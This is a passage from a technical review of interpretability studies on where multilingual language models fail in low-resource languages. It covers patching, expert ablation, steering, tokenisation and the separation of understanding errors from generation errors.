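The order of the steps is less certain. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, the stage in which only the language changed was weaker, so the two steps seem to overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall, so we can't assume the layer numbers apply to questions about capitals.

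None of the main tests has a low-resource target language. The nearest case is a side experiment in which the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote definitions in Estonian from averaged states. The researchers scored the definitions by how close their meaning was to dictionary definitions, which might not reveal bad Estonian. The word-translation tests use words that the models generally translate well. They show that the late layers can turn a shared concept into Chinese, but not whether those layers could turn it into a low-resource language such as Marathi.

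### Copying states from successful runs into failed ones

In November 2026, Qian and Scherrer applied patching to failures in the reading test described earlier and in translation. For translation, they ran the same sentence in a direction the model handles well, such as Hindi to English, and in one it handles badly, such as Kashmiri to English.

The main experiments used a 34-layer Gemma 3 model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and repeat experiments used Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 22 pairs of translation directions mostly contrast Kashmiri, Khmer, Ukrainian or Nynorsk (the less used of Norway's two written standards) with English, Hindi, Chinese, Russian, Swedish or German. An automatic quality score classified translations as good or bad. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each intervention changed a single state at the last position of the prompt while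 the model produced its first token.

To separate the effect of the sentence's meaning from a general switch to English, Qian and Scherrer compared the state from the same sentence with two controls: a state from a different sentence and the average state of all the good runs. The table gives the changes in chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation. The middle columns show how much closer the output came to the English translation in six pairs where only the good run was supposed to produce English. The last column covers seven pairs where both runs had the same target language.

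| Copied state | Towards English, layer 15 | Towards English, layer 16 | Same target language, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | +8.0 | +28.5 | +1.8 |
| Different sentence | +7.8 | +28.5 | −2.4 |
| Average of good runs | +5.8 | +31.8 | −0.3 |

At layer 16, the output switched to English whichever state was copied. Adding the average difference between good and bad runs as a steering vector had the same effect (+29.4). Meaning began to matter at layer 17, where the right sentence helped and the wrong one hurt.

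Other target languages took effect later, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and less completely. Copying a state from a translation into Chinese switched at most 44 percent of Khmer outputs to Chinese. The maximum was 12 percent for Nynorsk to Swedish and 8 percent for Ukrainian to Russian. The order was the same in the other two models, Qwen and Llama, which each have 32 layers. English took effect at layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, meaning took effect one layer later, and the specific language took effect at layers 28 and 24. The changes were gradual in Llama.

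These results fit those of Dumas and colleagues better than they first appear to. Their donor prompt was in Italian, and in Gemma, well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet, including Italian, took hold at about the same depth as English.

The logit lens gave much the same timing. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, the lens assigned Cyrillic tokens 5 to 10 percent of the probability up to layer 23, then 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent near the end. So the lens seems fairly reliable for detecting when the language changes, even if it is less reliable for identifying which concept the model uses.

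A difference that can be read from a model's state does not always affect its output. Qian and Scherrer used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state into a small number of active features, and found features that clearly separated Ukrainian from Russian at layers 24 and 25, but changing those features did not change the output language. Even copying the entire state at that depth switched only 6 to 7 percent of outputs between such closely related languages, compared with 0 to 3 percent without intervention. Other positions in the text may control the choice of language. Copying a state easily switched the output to English, but they found no small set of features that could do the same.

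The gain of 1.8 points is the study's best evidence on whether the right meaning repairs a bad translation, but it is weak evidence about output in low-resource languages. Of the 1,403 sentences used to measure it, 794 are translated into English, 262 into Nynorsk, 188 into Chinese and 159 into German. Kashmiri and Khmer are only source languages. The gain therefore mainly reflects correcting how the model reads a low-resource language.

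The effect is also small because the badly understood sentence remains in the prompt and a single altered state has to influence a long translation. In the reading test, where the answer is one letter, copying the state from the same question in a better-handled language repaired most of the errors, including some on questions in Khmer and Nepali. The late layers could produce the right letter once they received a good state, so those failures arose earlier in the model. However, because the answer is only a letter, this test doesn't show whether the late layers can turn a good state into Khmer text.

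When the bad run was supposed to produce Kashmiri or Khmer and the good run had a different target, success meant moving the output away from the low-resource language. Gemma was already weak at producing Kashmiri. In one set of sentences, a language-identification program labelled 92 percent of Gemma's unmodified Kashmiri translations as Hindi, although the program may have confused two languages written in the same script.

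A more direct test of conversion would start with a Spanish word that a model fails to translate into Marathi. Researchers could replace the word's state with an averaged concept of the kind Dumas and colleagues used, which the model is known to convert into Chinese. If the right Marathi word then appeared, the original state would have caused the failure. If it did not, the cause would be the late layers or a lack of Marathi vocabulary. Qian and Scherrer's transfer from English–Nynorsk runs to Chinese–Nynorsk runs comes closest to this test, but Nynorsk resembles better-resourced Scandinavian languages and is much easier for a model than Marathi.

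### Disabling experts in the late layers

Damaging the late layers is another way to find out what they do. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

The researchers recorded which experts the router selected for the same reading material in ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if it was among the 15 experts in its layer that the router selected most often for that language, and if that language accounted for more than 40 percent of the expert's selections after adjusting for the amount of text. They then blocked these experts in the last five of the model's 48 layers and gave the model school mathematics problems. They measured accuracy,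 the share of problems it solved correctly, and consistency, whether it wrote in the language of the problem.

| Language whose experts they blocked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86% | 88% | 88% | 4% |
| German | 89% | 90% | 86% | 12% |
| Japanese | 86% | 83% | 75% | 51% |
| Spanish | 93% | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 98% | 25% |
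| Swahili | 55% | 20% | 91% | 86% |

In French and German, the model still solved the problems but mixed other languages into its answers, as one would expect if earlier layers find the solution and late layers control the language. The model also lost control of the language outside mathematics. In a translation test that named the required language, consistency in French fell from 91 to 13 percent, and it collapsed even when the model only had to reproduce a text in the same language. Blocking the experts of other languages had almost no effect on consistency, so the damage was specific to the language whose experts were blocked.

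Chen and colleagues tested Bengali and Swahili, which they class as low-resource, as target languages, but the clean separation largely disappears there. Bengali lost accuracy as well as consistency, although the paper's detailed results put its accuracy after the intervention at 76 percent rather than 72. The pattern was reversed in Swahili, where the model mostly kept writing Swahili but could no longer solve the problems.

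One possible reason is that low-resource languages had more exclusive experts, so blocking them removed more of the model. These experts may also do more than select a language. Either way, the Swahili result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layers only translate a finished answer. Blocking the Swahili experts in the first five layers reduced accuracy even more, to 7 percent, without making the answers less consistent.

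In a separate experiment, researchers made the router favour experts associated with English in layers 10 to 39. On another mathematics test, accuracy rose from 53 to 60 percent in Swahili but by less than a point in Bengali. The same change in the early or late layers made results worse. The gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers reported results for the best-performing intervention strength. Even so, the results suggest that part of the model's difficulty with Swahili lies in its middle layers.

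Damaging a model this way can show what it needs to work, but can't show that weak late-layer experts cause its ordinary mistakes. The consistency score also doesn't count wrong words in the right language as errors.

### Features that control the output language

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (first released in November 2025) looked for the parts of the late layers that determine the language. A cross-layer transcoder is trained to approximate one component in every layer. It expresses what that component does as a few active features, each of which can contribute to any later layer. This lets researchers trace a predicted word back through the features that led to it.

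The researchers trained small models, with up to 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Features in the middle layers responded to several languages, even in a model trained without English. A shared concept space therefore does not depend on English, although the space may shift towards English when English dominates the training text.

In the late layers, a few features were active on at least half the tokens of one language. The researchers switched off these features for one language and added those of another, at the strengths those had on a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose considerably in the ranking, but usually needed further adjustments to reach first place. These features influence the output language but do not seem to control it completely.

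The researchers then trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that favoured the target language became stronger. That fits the idea that weak conversion holds these languages back. But language-specific features are concentrated in the late layers anyway, so extra training in one language would probably change those layers most, wherever the original weakness lay. The study also found an early problem in Arabic, where the tokeniser cut words into small fragments and the first few layers used much of their capacity to reassemble them.

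None of the five languages is low-resource in general. The most uneven training mixture was 90 percent English and 2.5 percent each of the other four, which partly imitates scarcity. But the main example of swapping languages comes from a model trained on equal amounts of all five.

### Steering along a language direction

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, August 2026) tested whether a single direction in a state controls the language. It used Qwen 3.5 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (one billion) with English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, so it has no low-resource target either.

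For each language pair, Srivastav collected the models' states on 20,000 sentence pairs and found the main directions in which the states varied. From these, Srivastav chose the direction that best separated the two languages, and steered the model by adding a multiple of it:

new state = old state + α · Δ · d

Here d is the direction, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it, and α sets the strength.

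Without steering, Qwen's answers to English prompts contained no Chinese characters. Steering toward Chinese at layer 18 of 24, with α set to 5, raised their share to 99 percent. A random direction of the same size raised it to only 3 percent, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the effect. Steering toward Spanish also worked, but at partly different depths, and steering in the last layer often made the model repeat itself.

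When Srivastav instead deleted the direction from Qwen's early or middle layers, the answers to Chinese prompts remained 89 percent Chinese. Deleting it from the last layer cut this to 18 percent, and the model switched to English. So the model did not depend on this direction in its middle layers, even though the language was easy to read there and the direction could be used to change it. The model probably carries the same information in other directions or at other positions. A concept read by the logit lens could be redundant in the same way, or the model might not use it at all.

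Srivastav concludes that steering changes the language and preserves the meaning, but some of the published examples don't support this. Given a Chinese news text about Bob Dylan and the Nobel Prize, the unsteered Qwen replied in Chinese that he had won the 2016 prize for literature. After steering towards English at layer 18, it replied that he had never won it. The study measured the language of the output and how repetitive it was, and left measures of translation quality to future work.

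## Why conversion may be weaker for low-resource languages

Late layers that can turn the concept "cat" into a French word may still fail to turn it into a Marathi one. The likely reason is that the model has seen much less Marathi, but this doesn't explain what goes wrong inside it. The tokeniser may cut Marathi words into too many pieces, the model's states may be too alike, or too few of its parts may handle the language. The model may also have barely started to learn the words. Most of the evidence for these causes is correlational.

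### Words in several pieces

Developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary from the most frequent pieces of text in a large collection, so a rare language gets few long pieces of its own. In Llama-2, for example, only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word fertility. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the tokeniser its developers started from averaged 2.1 tokens per word in Hindi, 3.1 in Marathi and 5.0 in Malayalam.

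To write a word, the model has to get every piece right. Suppose it gives each correct piece a probability of 0.9 once the earlier pieces are in place. A word of one piece then comes out right with a probability of 0.9, but for a word of five pieces the probability is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If each piece had a 0.7 chance of being correct, the model would get the whole five-piece word right only 17 percent of the time. Bafna and colleagues accept an output only if the whole word matches, so one wrong piece can count as a conversion failure even when the concept is readable.

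The model also can't take back a token it has already written. Körner and colleagues asked a small model to translate the German word *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French. It copied the first token, "irr", and then completed it as *irréparable*, a French word with the wrong meaning. Once it had written "irr", it could no longer produce the correct translation, *erroné*.

The calculation probably makes splitting look worse than it is, because the first piece of a word often leaves little choice about the rest. If the first piece has a probability of 0.9 and the other four have 0.99 each, the whole word succeeds 86 percent of the time. Later pieces can still go wrong when the model hasn't learned the spelling well, or when they contain an ending that changes the meaning, as in the Marathi words for "in the house" and "from the house". A model trained on plenty of Marathi would predict both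 spellings and endings more reliably. The number of pieces therefore matters most when the model has also been trained on little text in the language.

### Splitting or scarcity?

Fertility and scarcity are hard to separate in real languages because they usually occur together. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a separate line for each of ten models on each of five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 lines, and 12 of the slopes remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

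Lundin and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data. Their test also measures comprehension, since the model only has to choose an answer. If splitting words into more pieces causes the loss, it harms reading as well as writing. It could still harm writing more, because the model has to choose each piece itself instead of receiving them all in the right order.

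Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked at how much of a model's vocabulary a language uses. Their token activation rate is

rate = number of different tokens in a sample of text / number of tokens in the vocabulary

A sample of 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen3 model's vocabulary, or 1.6 percent. Across 22 translation directions, using a larger share of the vocabulary went with better translations in almost every system, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The share was notably low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew.

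However, Qian and Scherrer use the rate as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they don't know for most models, so the correlation can't show that the vocabulary itself is the cause. The correlation also isn't specific to writing in a language. For Khmer, the test covers only translation into English, so the poor scores can't come from a failure to produce Khmer words.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tries to separate the two factors, but for a different outcome. It measures how strongly a model's persona as a helpful assistant shows up in its internal states in different languages. A language's share of web text still predicted the strength of this signal after the researchers accounted for fertility. Among the 26 languages that put spaces between words, fertility did not significantly improve the prediction. If word production behaves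 the same way, scarcity matters more than splitting, but producing a word is very different from expressing a persona.

Comparisons between tokenisers are inconclusive too. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares three models on Nepali in Latin letters. Gemma-2-2B, whose tokeniser split words least, had the lowest scores. But the tokenisers differed little, at 2.7 to 3.0 tokens per word, and Gemma-2-2B uses 22.6 percent of its parameters for its large vocabulary, which leaves fewer for everything else. The paper cites controlled experiments in which the number of tokens per word did not reliably predict performance, but also a finding that models do better with a tokeniser that produces shorter sequences if nothing else changes.

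Developers can reduce splitting by adding tokens to the vocabulary. The developers of the Indic model cut the average over eight Indian languages from 3.5 to 2.2 tokens per word. Alastruey and colleagues doubled the vocabulary of Llama 3 to 256,000 tokens, which shortened the average sentence in 212 languages from 80.7 tokens to 44.8. With shorter sequences, a model needs less computation in these languages, but it doesn't necessarily produce better words. It has to learn when to use each new token, and it has few examples in a low-resource language.

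### States that point in similar directions

The models' internal states may be another cause. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Francois Meyer and Jan Buys ran sentences in 30 languages through nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the languages by the number of characters in MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text. English, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch each have more than 200 billion characters, while Luganda, Ewe, Twi, Lingala, Wolof and Oromo each have fewer than 100 million.

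They used two measures. The cosine similarity of two states a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Meyer and Buys averaged it over 1,000 random pairs of tokens in each language and layer. IsoScore measures how evenly a set of states varies across all available dimensions. It is 1 if the states vary equally in every dimension and close to 0 if nearly all the variation lies along a few.

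Both could affect conversion. If the states that should produce the Twi words for "cat" and "dog" are almost parallel, a small error may result in the wrong word.

The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the amount of text in a language, for the largest model in each family. A negative correlation for similarity means that states are more alike in languages with less text, and a positive one for IsoScore means that states in those languages vary less evenly.

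| Depth in the model | Similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity, Qwen3 8B | Similarity, Gemma 3 12B | IsoScore, Llama 3.1 8B | IsoScore, Qwen3 8B | IsoScore, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| One quarter | −0.93 | −0.73 | 0.38 | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| Half | −0.93 | −0.89 | −0.71 | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.55 |
| Three quarters | −0.90 | −0.89 | −0.81 | 0.07 | −0.39 | 0.71 |
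| Final layer | −0.95 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

In Llama, similarity correlates with the amount of text almost as strongly a quarter of the way through the model as at the end. The late layers can't have caused a pattern that appears this early, and the states they receive may already be too alike. In Qwen and Gemma, the correlation is weaker in the final layer than three quarters of the way through.

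The IsoScore correlation looks more like a late effect, at least in Llama and Qwen, where it is weak or slightly negative through the middle layers and strong in the last one. In Gemma, it is strongest three quarters of the way through the layers. Meyer and Buys emphasise the final layer because it is the only one where both measures point the same way in all nine models. This consistency doesn't mean that the difference between languages is largest there. A rank correlation of 0.85 describes the order of the languages, and the differences in IsoScore are small.

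Similar states needn't be harmful either. If every Twi state contained the same component pushing the model towards Twi, that component would raise the average similarity and might also make the model write Twi more reliably. IsoScore ignores a component that all the states share, so a low IsoScore is better evidence that the states lack variety. But the tokeniser could also reduce variety. When it cuts a language into a small set of short pieces, the model predicts the same few pieces repeatedly, and the states it needs for this may differ less.

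The results for Amharic suggest that the tokeniser does play some part. Amharic is the only one of the 30 languages not written in Latin script, it shares no tokens with the others, and its measurements weren't what the amount of Amharic text would predict. The general pattern held when the researchers excluded Amharic.

### Making the states less similar

Meyer and Buys then changed the geometry to see whether the models improved. They gave all nine models continued pretraining in ten African languages, one language at a time, on between 6 million words (Oromo) and 152 million words (Hausa). In one version, they added a penalty for similar states in the final layer:

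training loss = usual prediction loss + average cosine similarity

Training minimises this sum, so the model has to predict the text well and keep its states apart. Another version penalised a low IsoScore instead. The table gives results for the similarity penalty in four of the larger models, with each score averaged over three tests and all ten languages.

| Model | Change in similarity, ordinary training | Change in similarity, with penalty | Score before | Score, ordinary training | Score, with penalty |
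|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.02 | −0.20 | 24.2% | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | −0.20 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | −0.69 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.18 | 33.0% | 36.3% | 36.4% |

The penalty made the states much less alike but barely changed the scores. In Qwen3 8B, average similarity fell by 0.69 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, but the score rose by only 0.1 points. Models with three billion parameters or fewer did not improve consistently with the penalty. The IsoScore version of the penalty did slightly worse than the similarity version in most of the larger models. By comparison, ordinary training on the same text added 3.3 points in the largest Gemma.

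This is fairly strong evidence against similarity as a major cause of poor results on these particular tests, but much weaker evidence about conversion. In the tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer multiple-choice questions, or solve mathematics problems with a number as the answer. A model that had become much better at finding Yoruba words would hardly score higher on any of them. Translation into the ten languages would have tested conversion better.

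### Fewer experts for Hebrew

Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, measured how widely two mixture-of-experts models spread Hebrew and English text across their experts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, each with 128 experts per layer for the router to choose from. The text came mostly from 1,300 matching passages of TED talks. For each layer, they calculated

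usage entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is expert i's share of the work. If all 128 experts did equal amounts, the entropy would be 7 bits. Through most of Qwen's 48 layers it was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits for both languages, which is the spread one would get from about 32 to 45 equally busy experts. In the last layers it fell sharply for Hebrew and stayed well above that level for English. Nemotron had a similar drop near the end.

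Bar Joseph and colleagues interpret this to mean that the last layers turn a shared meaning into words of a particular language, and that a router trained on little Hebrew learns only a few routes for this step. This is reasonable and fits the conversion hypothesis well, but the measurement doesn't establish it. A narrow set of experts could be a sign of specialisation, and the study doesn't test whether it causes errors in Hebrew words. The tokeniser is again another possible explanation, since text made of a few recurring tokens might need fewer experts. The researchers acknowledge that differences in tokenisation may affect their figures.

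The second language they checked, Japanese, showed nearly the same late drop in Qwen, which they take as a sign that the drop comes from underrepresentation in the training data. But Japanese has far more text than Hebrew, let alone Yoruba. If Hebrew and Japanese show the same drop, a simple shortage of text may not be the cause. A comparison with French or Chinese would show whether the drop occurs in every language except English.

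The researchers also continued pretraining both models on a mixture of about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. The models then used a wider range of experts for Hebrew than for English in most layers. The late drop largely disappeared in Nemotron, while Qwen kept part of it. The share of experts used about equally for both languages rose from 44 to 68 percent in Qwen and from 73 to 99 percent in Nemotron.

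Average scores on six Hebrew tests rose from 61.9 to 62.7 in Qwen and from 65.6 to 68.0 in Nemotron. Bar Joseph and colleagues think these gains match the repairs, because the model with the more complete repair improved more. The individual test scores fit this pattern less well. Translation probably depends on conversion more than the other tests do, but Nemotron gained only half a point on it, while Qwen, with its partial repair, gained 7.3. Nemotron's largest gain was 14 points on Israeli trivia, which seems to reflect new knowledge more than better access to words.

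The Japanese results fit the conversion account better. After continued pretraining on a large Japanese corpus, another version of Qwen no longer had the late drop. It improved much more at writing Japanese than at reading it. Its score for translation from English into Japanese rose from 17.7 to 24.0, while its score for translation from Japanese into English rose only from 21.5 to 22.2. But the training changed the whole model, and that much Japanese text would probably improve its Japanese writing whatever happened to the experts. To find out whether the routing matters, researchers would have to widen it without teaching the model any new Japanese.

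### Copying before translating

All these studies examine models after their original training. Körner and colleagues instead tracked how word translation develops, by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch and saving it 200 times along the way. Half of its 37 billion training tokens were English, and the rest were divided equally among Chinese, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

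The model learned to copy before it learned to translate. Early on, it often answered with a word from the examples in the prompt, and a little later it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate. By 9.5 billion training tokens, it could repeat a word on request 94 percent of the time, and it preferred the grammatical sentence in more than 90 percent of the test pairs in each of six European languages. But it didn't correctly translate any word that shared no tokens with its translation until about 11 billion training tokens. A model can therefore learn much of a language's grammar before it can translate foreign words into that language.

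To find out when different parts of the model developed, the researchers combined the early and late layers of the finished model with middle layers from an older version. With middle layers from about halfway through training, this hybrid reached 90 percent of the finished model's accuracy. The shared part of the translation mechanism was nearly ready when the model as a whole still translated much less well.

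We would expect this if the model learns conversion last, but the other combinations don't point to the late layers in particular. For the first half of training, putting older late layers into the finished model gave results about as good as putting in older middle layers, and after that the results were only slightly worse. Every combination with the finished early layers did better than the older model, but adding only the finished middle layers did not improve it. Converting into the shared space seems to have limited the model at least as much as converting out of it.

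The finished model was also clearly more accurate when translating into English than out of it, which suggests that words are easier to produce in a language that dominates the training text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did somewhat better into Chinese and Japanese than out of them, and these had no more text than French or German. The researchers suggest that words are easier to retrieve when a language has its own script.

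The frequency of individual words also explained little. The researchers counted how often the model had seen the source word, the target word, and the two close together. These counts accounted for only 8.7 percent of the variation in when the model first translated a pair correctly, and the target word's own frequency contributed less than a fifth of that. However, all the words were fairly common and the calculation left out pairs that the model never learned, so the result may not hold for a word that appears ten times in the whole training text.

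Learning was also unstable. The model translated 58 percent of the word pairs correctly at some point during training, but only 32 percent at the end. Many words were therefore only partly learned, which blurs the distinction between lacking a Marathi word and having it but failing to produce it. More training text seems to help. EuroLLM, a multilingual model of the same size trained on about a hundred times as much text, scored 61 percent on the same test.

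None of the nine languages is low-resource, so any conclusion about Marathi or Twi is an extrapolation. By the time the model could translate between unrelated words, it had seen roughly 700 million tokens of each language other than English. Many languages don't have that much text online. A model might never get past the copying stage in such a language, especially if it can copy words from a larger related language. Even at the end of training, about half of the errors in translating between Spanish and Portuguese were copies of the source word.

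A rare language may have an advantage over these nine if the model has already built its shared middle layers from other languages. The model then has to learn only how to connect the new language to those layers, which might take far less text. It would still need to learn one connection for understanding the language and another for writing it.

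## Failures of understanding and recall before the late layers

A model that misreads a Swahili question will usually answer it wrongly, even if its late layers work well. The strongest evidence against a late-layer explanation is an experiment in which most of the errors disappeared when researchers also gave models the same question in English.

In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (October 2025), Kang, Hwang and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning mostly in English, whatever the language of the question, and then usually reply in the question's language. In one example, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B received a Swahili word problem about oranges. It wrote in its reasoning that the question was confusing, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and got the answer wrong.

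### Understanding, reasoning and generation

Kang and colleagues divide the process into understanding the question, reasoning in English, and generating the reply. They used two interventions to find out how much accuracy the model loses at each stage:

- **Translation:** They began the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, worded as if it were the model's own reading. The original question stayed in the prompt.
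- **Answer from the reasoning:** They took the final answer from the reasoning and ignored the reply, so a mistake in writing the reply could not count against the model.

They ran the model with neither intervention, with each one alone, and with both. S_0, S_U, S_T and S_UT are the accuracies in those four conditions, where U stands for the translation and T for taking the answer from the reasoning trace. S_best is the model's highest accuracy in any language without an intervention. Then

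gap = S_best − S_0

understanding = ½ [(S_U − S_0) + (S_UT − S_T)]

generation = ½ [(S_T − S_0) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = gap − understanding − generation

How much the translation helps may depend on whether the answer also comes from the reasoning. The formulas therefore average each intervention's effect with and without the other. Negative results for understanding or generation count as zero. Reasoning has no intervention of its own, so the formulas assign it the remainder.

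### The Swahili calculation

The clearest case is Qwen3-4B on Polymath-Low, a set of 125 school mathematics problems in each language. The model solved 96.5 percent in English. These are its results in Swahili:

| Condition | Accuracy in Swahili |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.3% |
| Answer from the reasoning | 31.7% |
| English translation | 88.0% |
| Both | 90.1% |

The formulas give

gap = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2

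understanding = ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

generation = ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Understanding accounts for 87 percent of the gap and generation for about 3 percent. The 2.25 points for generation may be partly noise, since the model's English accuracy also changed by 1.3 points when the researchers repeated the English question in its reasoning.

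The same formulas apply to the other models' published Swahili accuracies. The figures are in percentage points and are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly.

| Model | Gap to best language | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83 | 66 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67 | 59 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

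The gap shrinks as the Qwen models grow, but failures of understanding remain the largest part of it in all five models. Problem difficulty made little difference. On competition-level mathematics, the translation raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili accuracy from 29 to 50 percent, close to its 54 percent in English.

Kang and colleagues also compared how well each model translated a language into English with its mathematics score in that language, as a share of its best score in any language. Across ten languages and five models, the correlation was 0.951. This fits their explanation, but the amount of text a model has seen in a language affects almost everything it does in that language, including translation into English. They did not report the correlation with translation out of English, which might also be high.

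A practical test further supports their explanation. They trained a small classifier to recognise failures of understanding from the model's final-layer state at the end of its reasoning, and supplied a machine translation only when the classifier flagged a failure. Translating about a fifth of the questions this way raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over the ten languages from 81.1 to 88.0 percent, compared with 89.4 percent when every question was translated. In Swahili, the classifier flagged 86 percent of the questions.

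### Faulty questions and later mistakes

The English translation could also help because the question in the other language is faulty. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google examined MGSM, a widely used set of translated mathematics problems that overlaps with Polymath-Low. One German translation turned a question about how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts into one about how many are. A model that understood the German perfectly would be marked wrong, and giving it a correct English version would appear to repair its understanding.

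Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program that extracts the answers. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored 98 to 99 percent in Swahili and could solve nearly all such problems in every one of the languages. But gpt-oss-20b still scored 81 percent in Swahili, compared with nearly 100 percent in English. Faulty questions therefore can't explain most of that gap, and they are even less likely to explain Qwen3-4B's 67-point loss.

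Faulty questions may explain some of the loss that the formulas attribute to reasoning. Qwen3-4B scores 8.5 points lower in German than in English, and adding the translation recovers less than 2 of those points. Since the faulty German question stays in the prompt, the model may have been choosing between two conflicting versions.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that poor understanding alone does not explain why models do worse in some languages. Native speakers translated and adapted 100 problem templates into each of 15 languages, including Marathi, and the researchers generated 20 versions of each template with different names and numbers. They estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model does about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English. When they followed the models' solutions step by step, the differences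 between languages appeared in the later steps, not in the initial reading of the problem.

This is hard to explain if the model cannot read the question, though a misreading may cause no error until the solution reaches the misread condition. The instructions were also in the language of the problem, so many of the models probably wrote their steps in that language. Poor Marathi in one step could then mislead the model in the next. Kang and colleagues' models reasoned in English, which avoided this risk.

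### A number needs no Swahili

The main objection to Kang and colleagues is that their test hardly requires a model to write Swahili. The answers are numbers or, in a second set of science questions, the letters of multiple-choice options. The models mostly replied in the language of the question, but only the number or letter counted. A reply full of wrong Swahili words would have received full marks if it ended in the correct number. The small share for generation therefore shows that models can copy a number from their reasoning into a reply, but it is almost no evidence of whether they can find the right Swahili words.

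Models look weaker on tests that require writing. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) covers 203 languages with tasks that include short stories, conversations with a teacher and translation. Models produced faulty output far more often than they refused, and they replied in the requested language much less reliably when it was low-resource. These results do not separate poor writing from poor understanding, but a test that checks only a numerical answer would miss many of the errors.

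Even with numerical answers, poor understanding can hide problems with generation. Without a translation, taking Qwen3-1.7B's answers from its reasoning instead of its reply raised Swahili accuracy by only 1.1 points, because the reasoning was nearly always wrong too. With a translation, the same change raised accuracy by 11.8 points, from 67.7 to 79.5 percent, because the model had reached many correct answers that it failed to give in its reply.

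### Why both results can hold

Bafna and colleagues' word-translation test mostly used Spanish and Hindi words that the models understood well, and required answers in languages such as Marathi. Kang and colleagues asked questions in languages such as Swahili, but required only a number as the answer. Each test made one part of the task easy, and most failures occurred in the other part: producing the word in Bafna's test and understanding the question in Kang's. When the source language was Telugu, however, Aya's word-translation failures were also mainly failures of understanding.

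Someone who asks a question in Swahili and wants an explanation in Swahili faces both difficulties. Suppose a model understands 60 percent of such questions, reasons correctly about 90 percent of those it understands, and writes half of its correct answers acceptably. If these chances are independent, its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27 percent

The model would reach 45 percent accuracy with perfect understanding, 54 percent with perfect writing, and 90 percent with both. Kang and colleagues' formulas would attribute 27 points of the improvement to understanding and 36 to generation. If only the kind of answer changed, so that the same model had to give just a number, which it could always write, its accuracy would start at 54 percent and the formulas would attribute all 36 points of improvement to understanding.

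The numbers are invented, but they show why a percentage from one task cannot establish where models fail in general. They also show that fixing one stage may help less than hoped while the other remains weak.

### A fact in a form the output does not read

Mathematics problems also make recall easy, because they supply the facts needed to solve them. In 78.3 percent of errors on factual questions, Lu and colleagues found no correct English answer at the layer they examined, but a hidden state can contain a fact that isn't readable as an English word.

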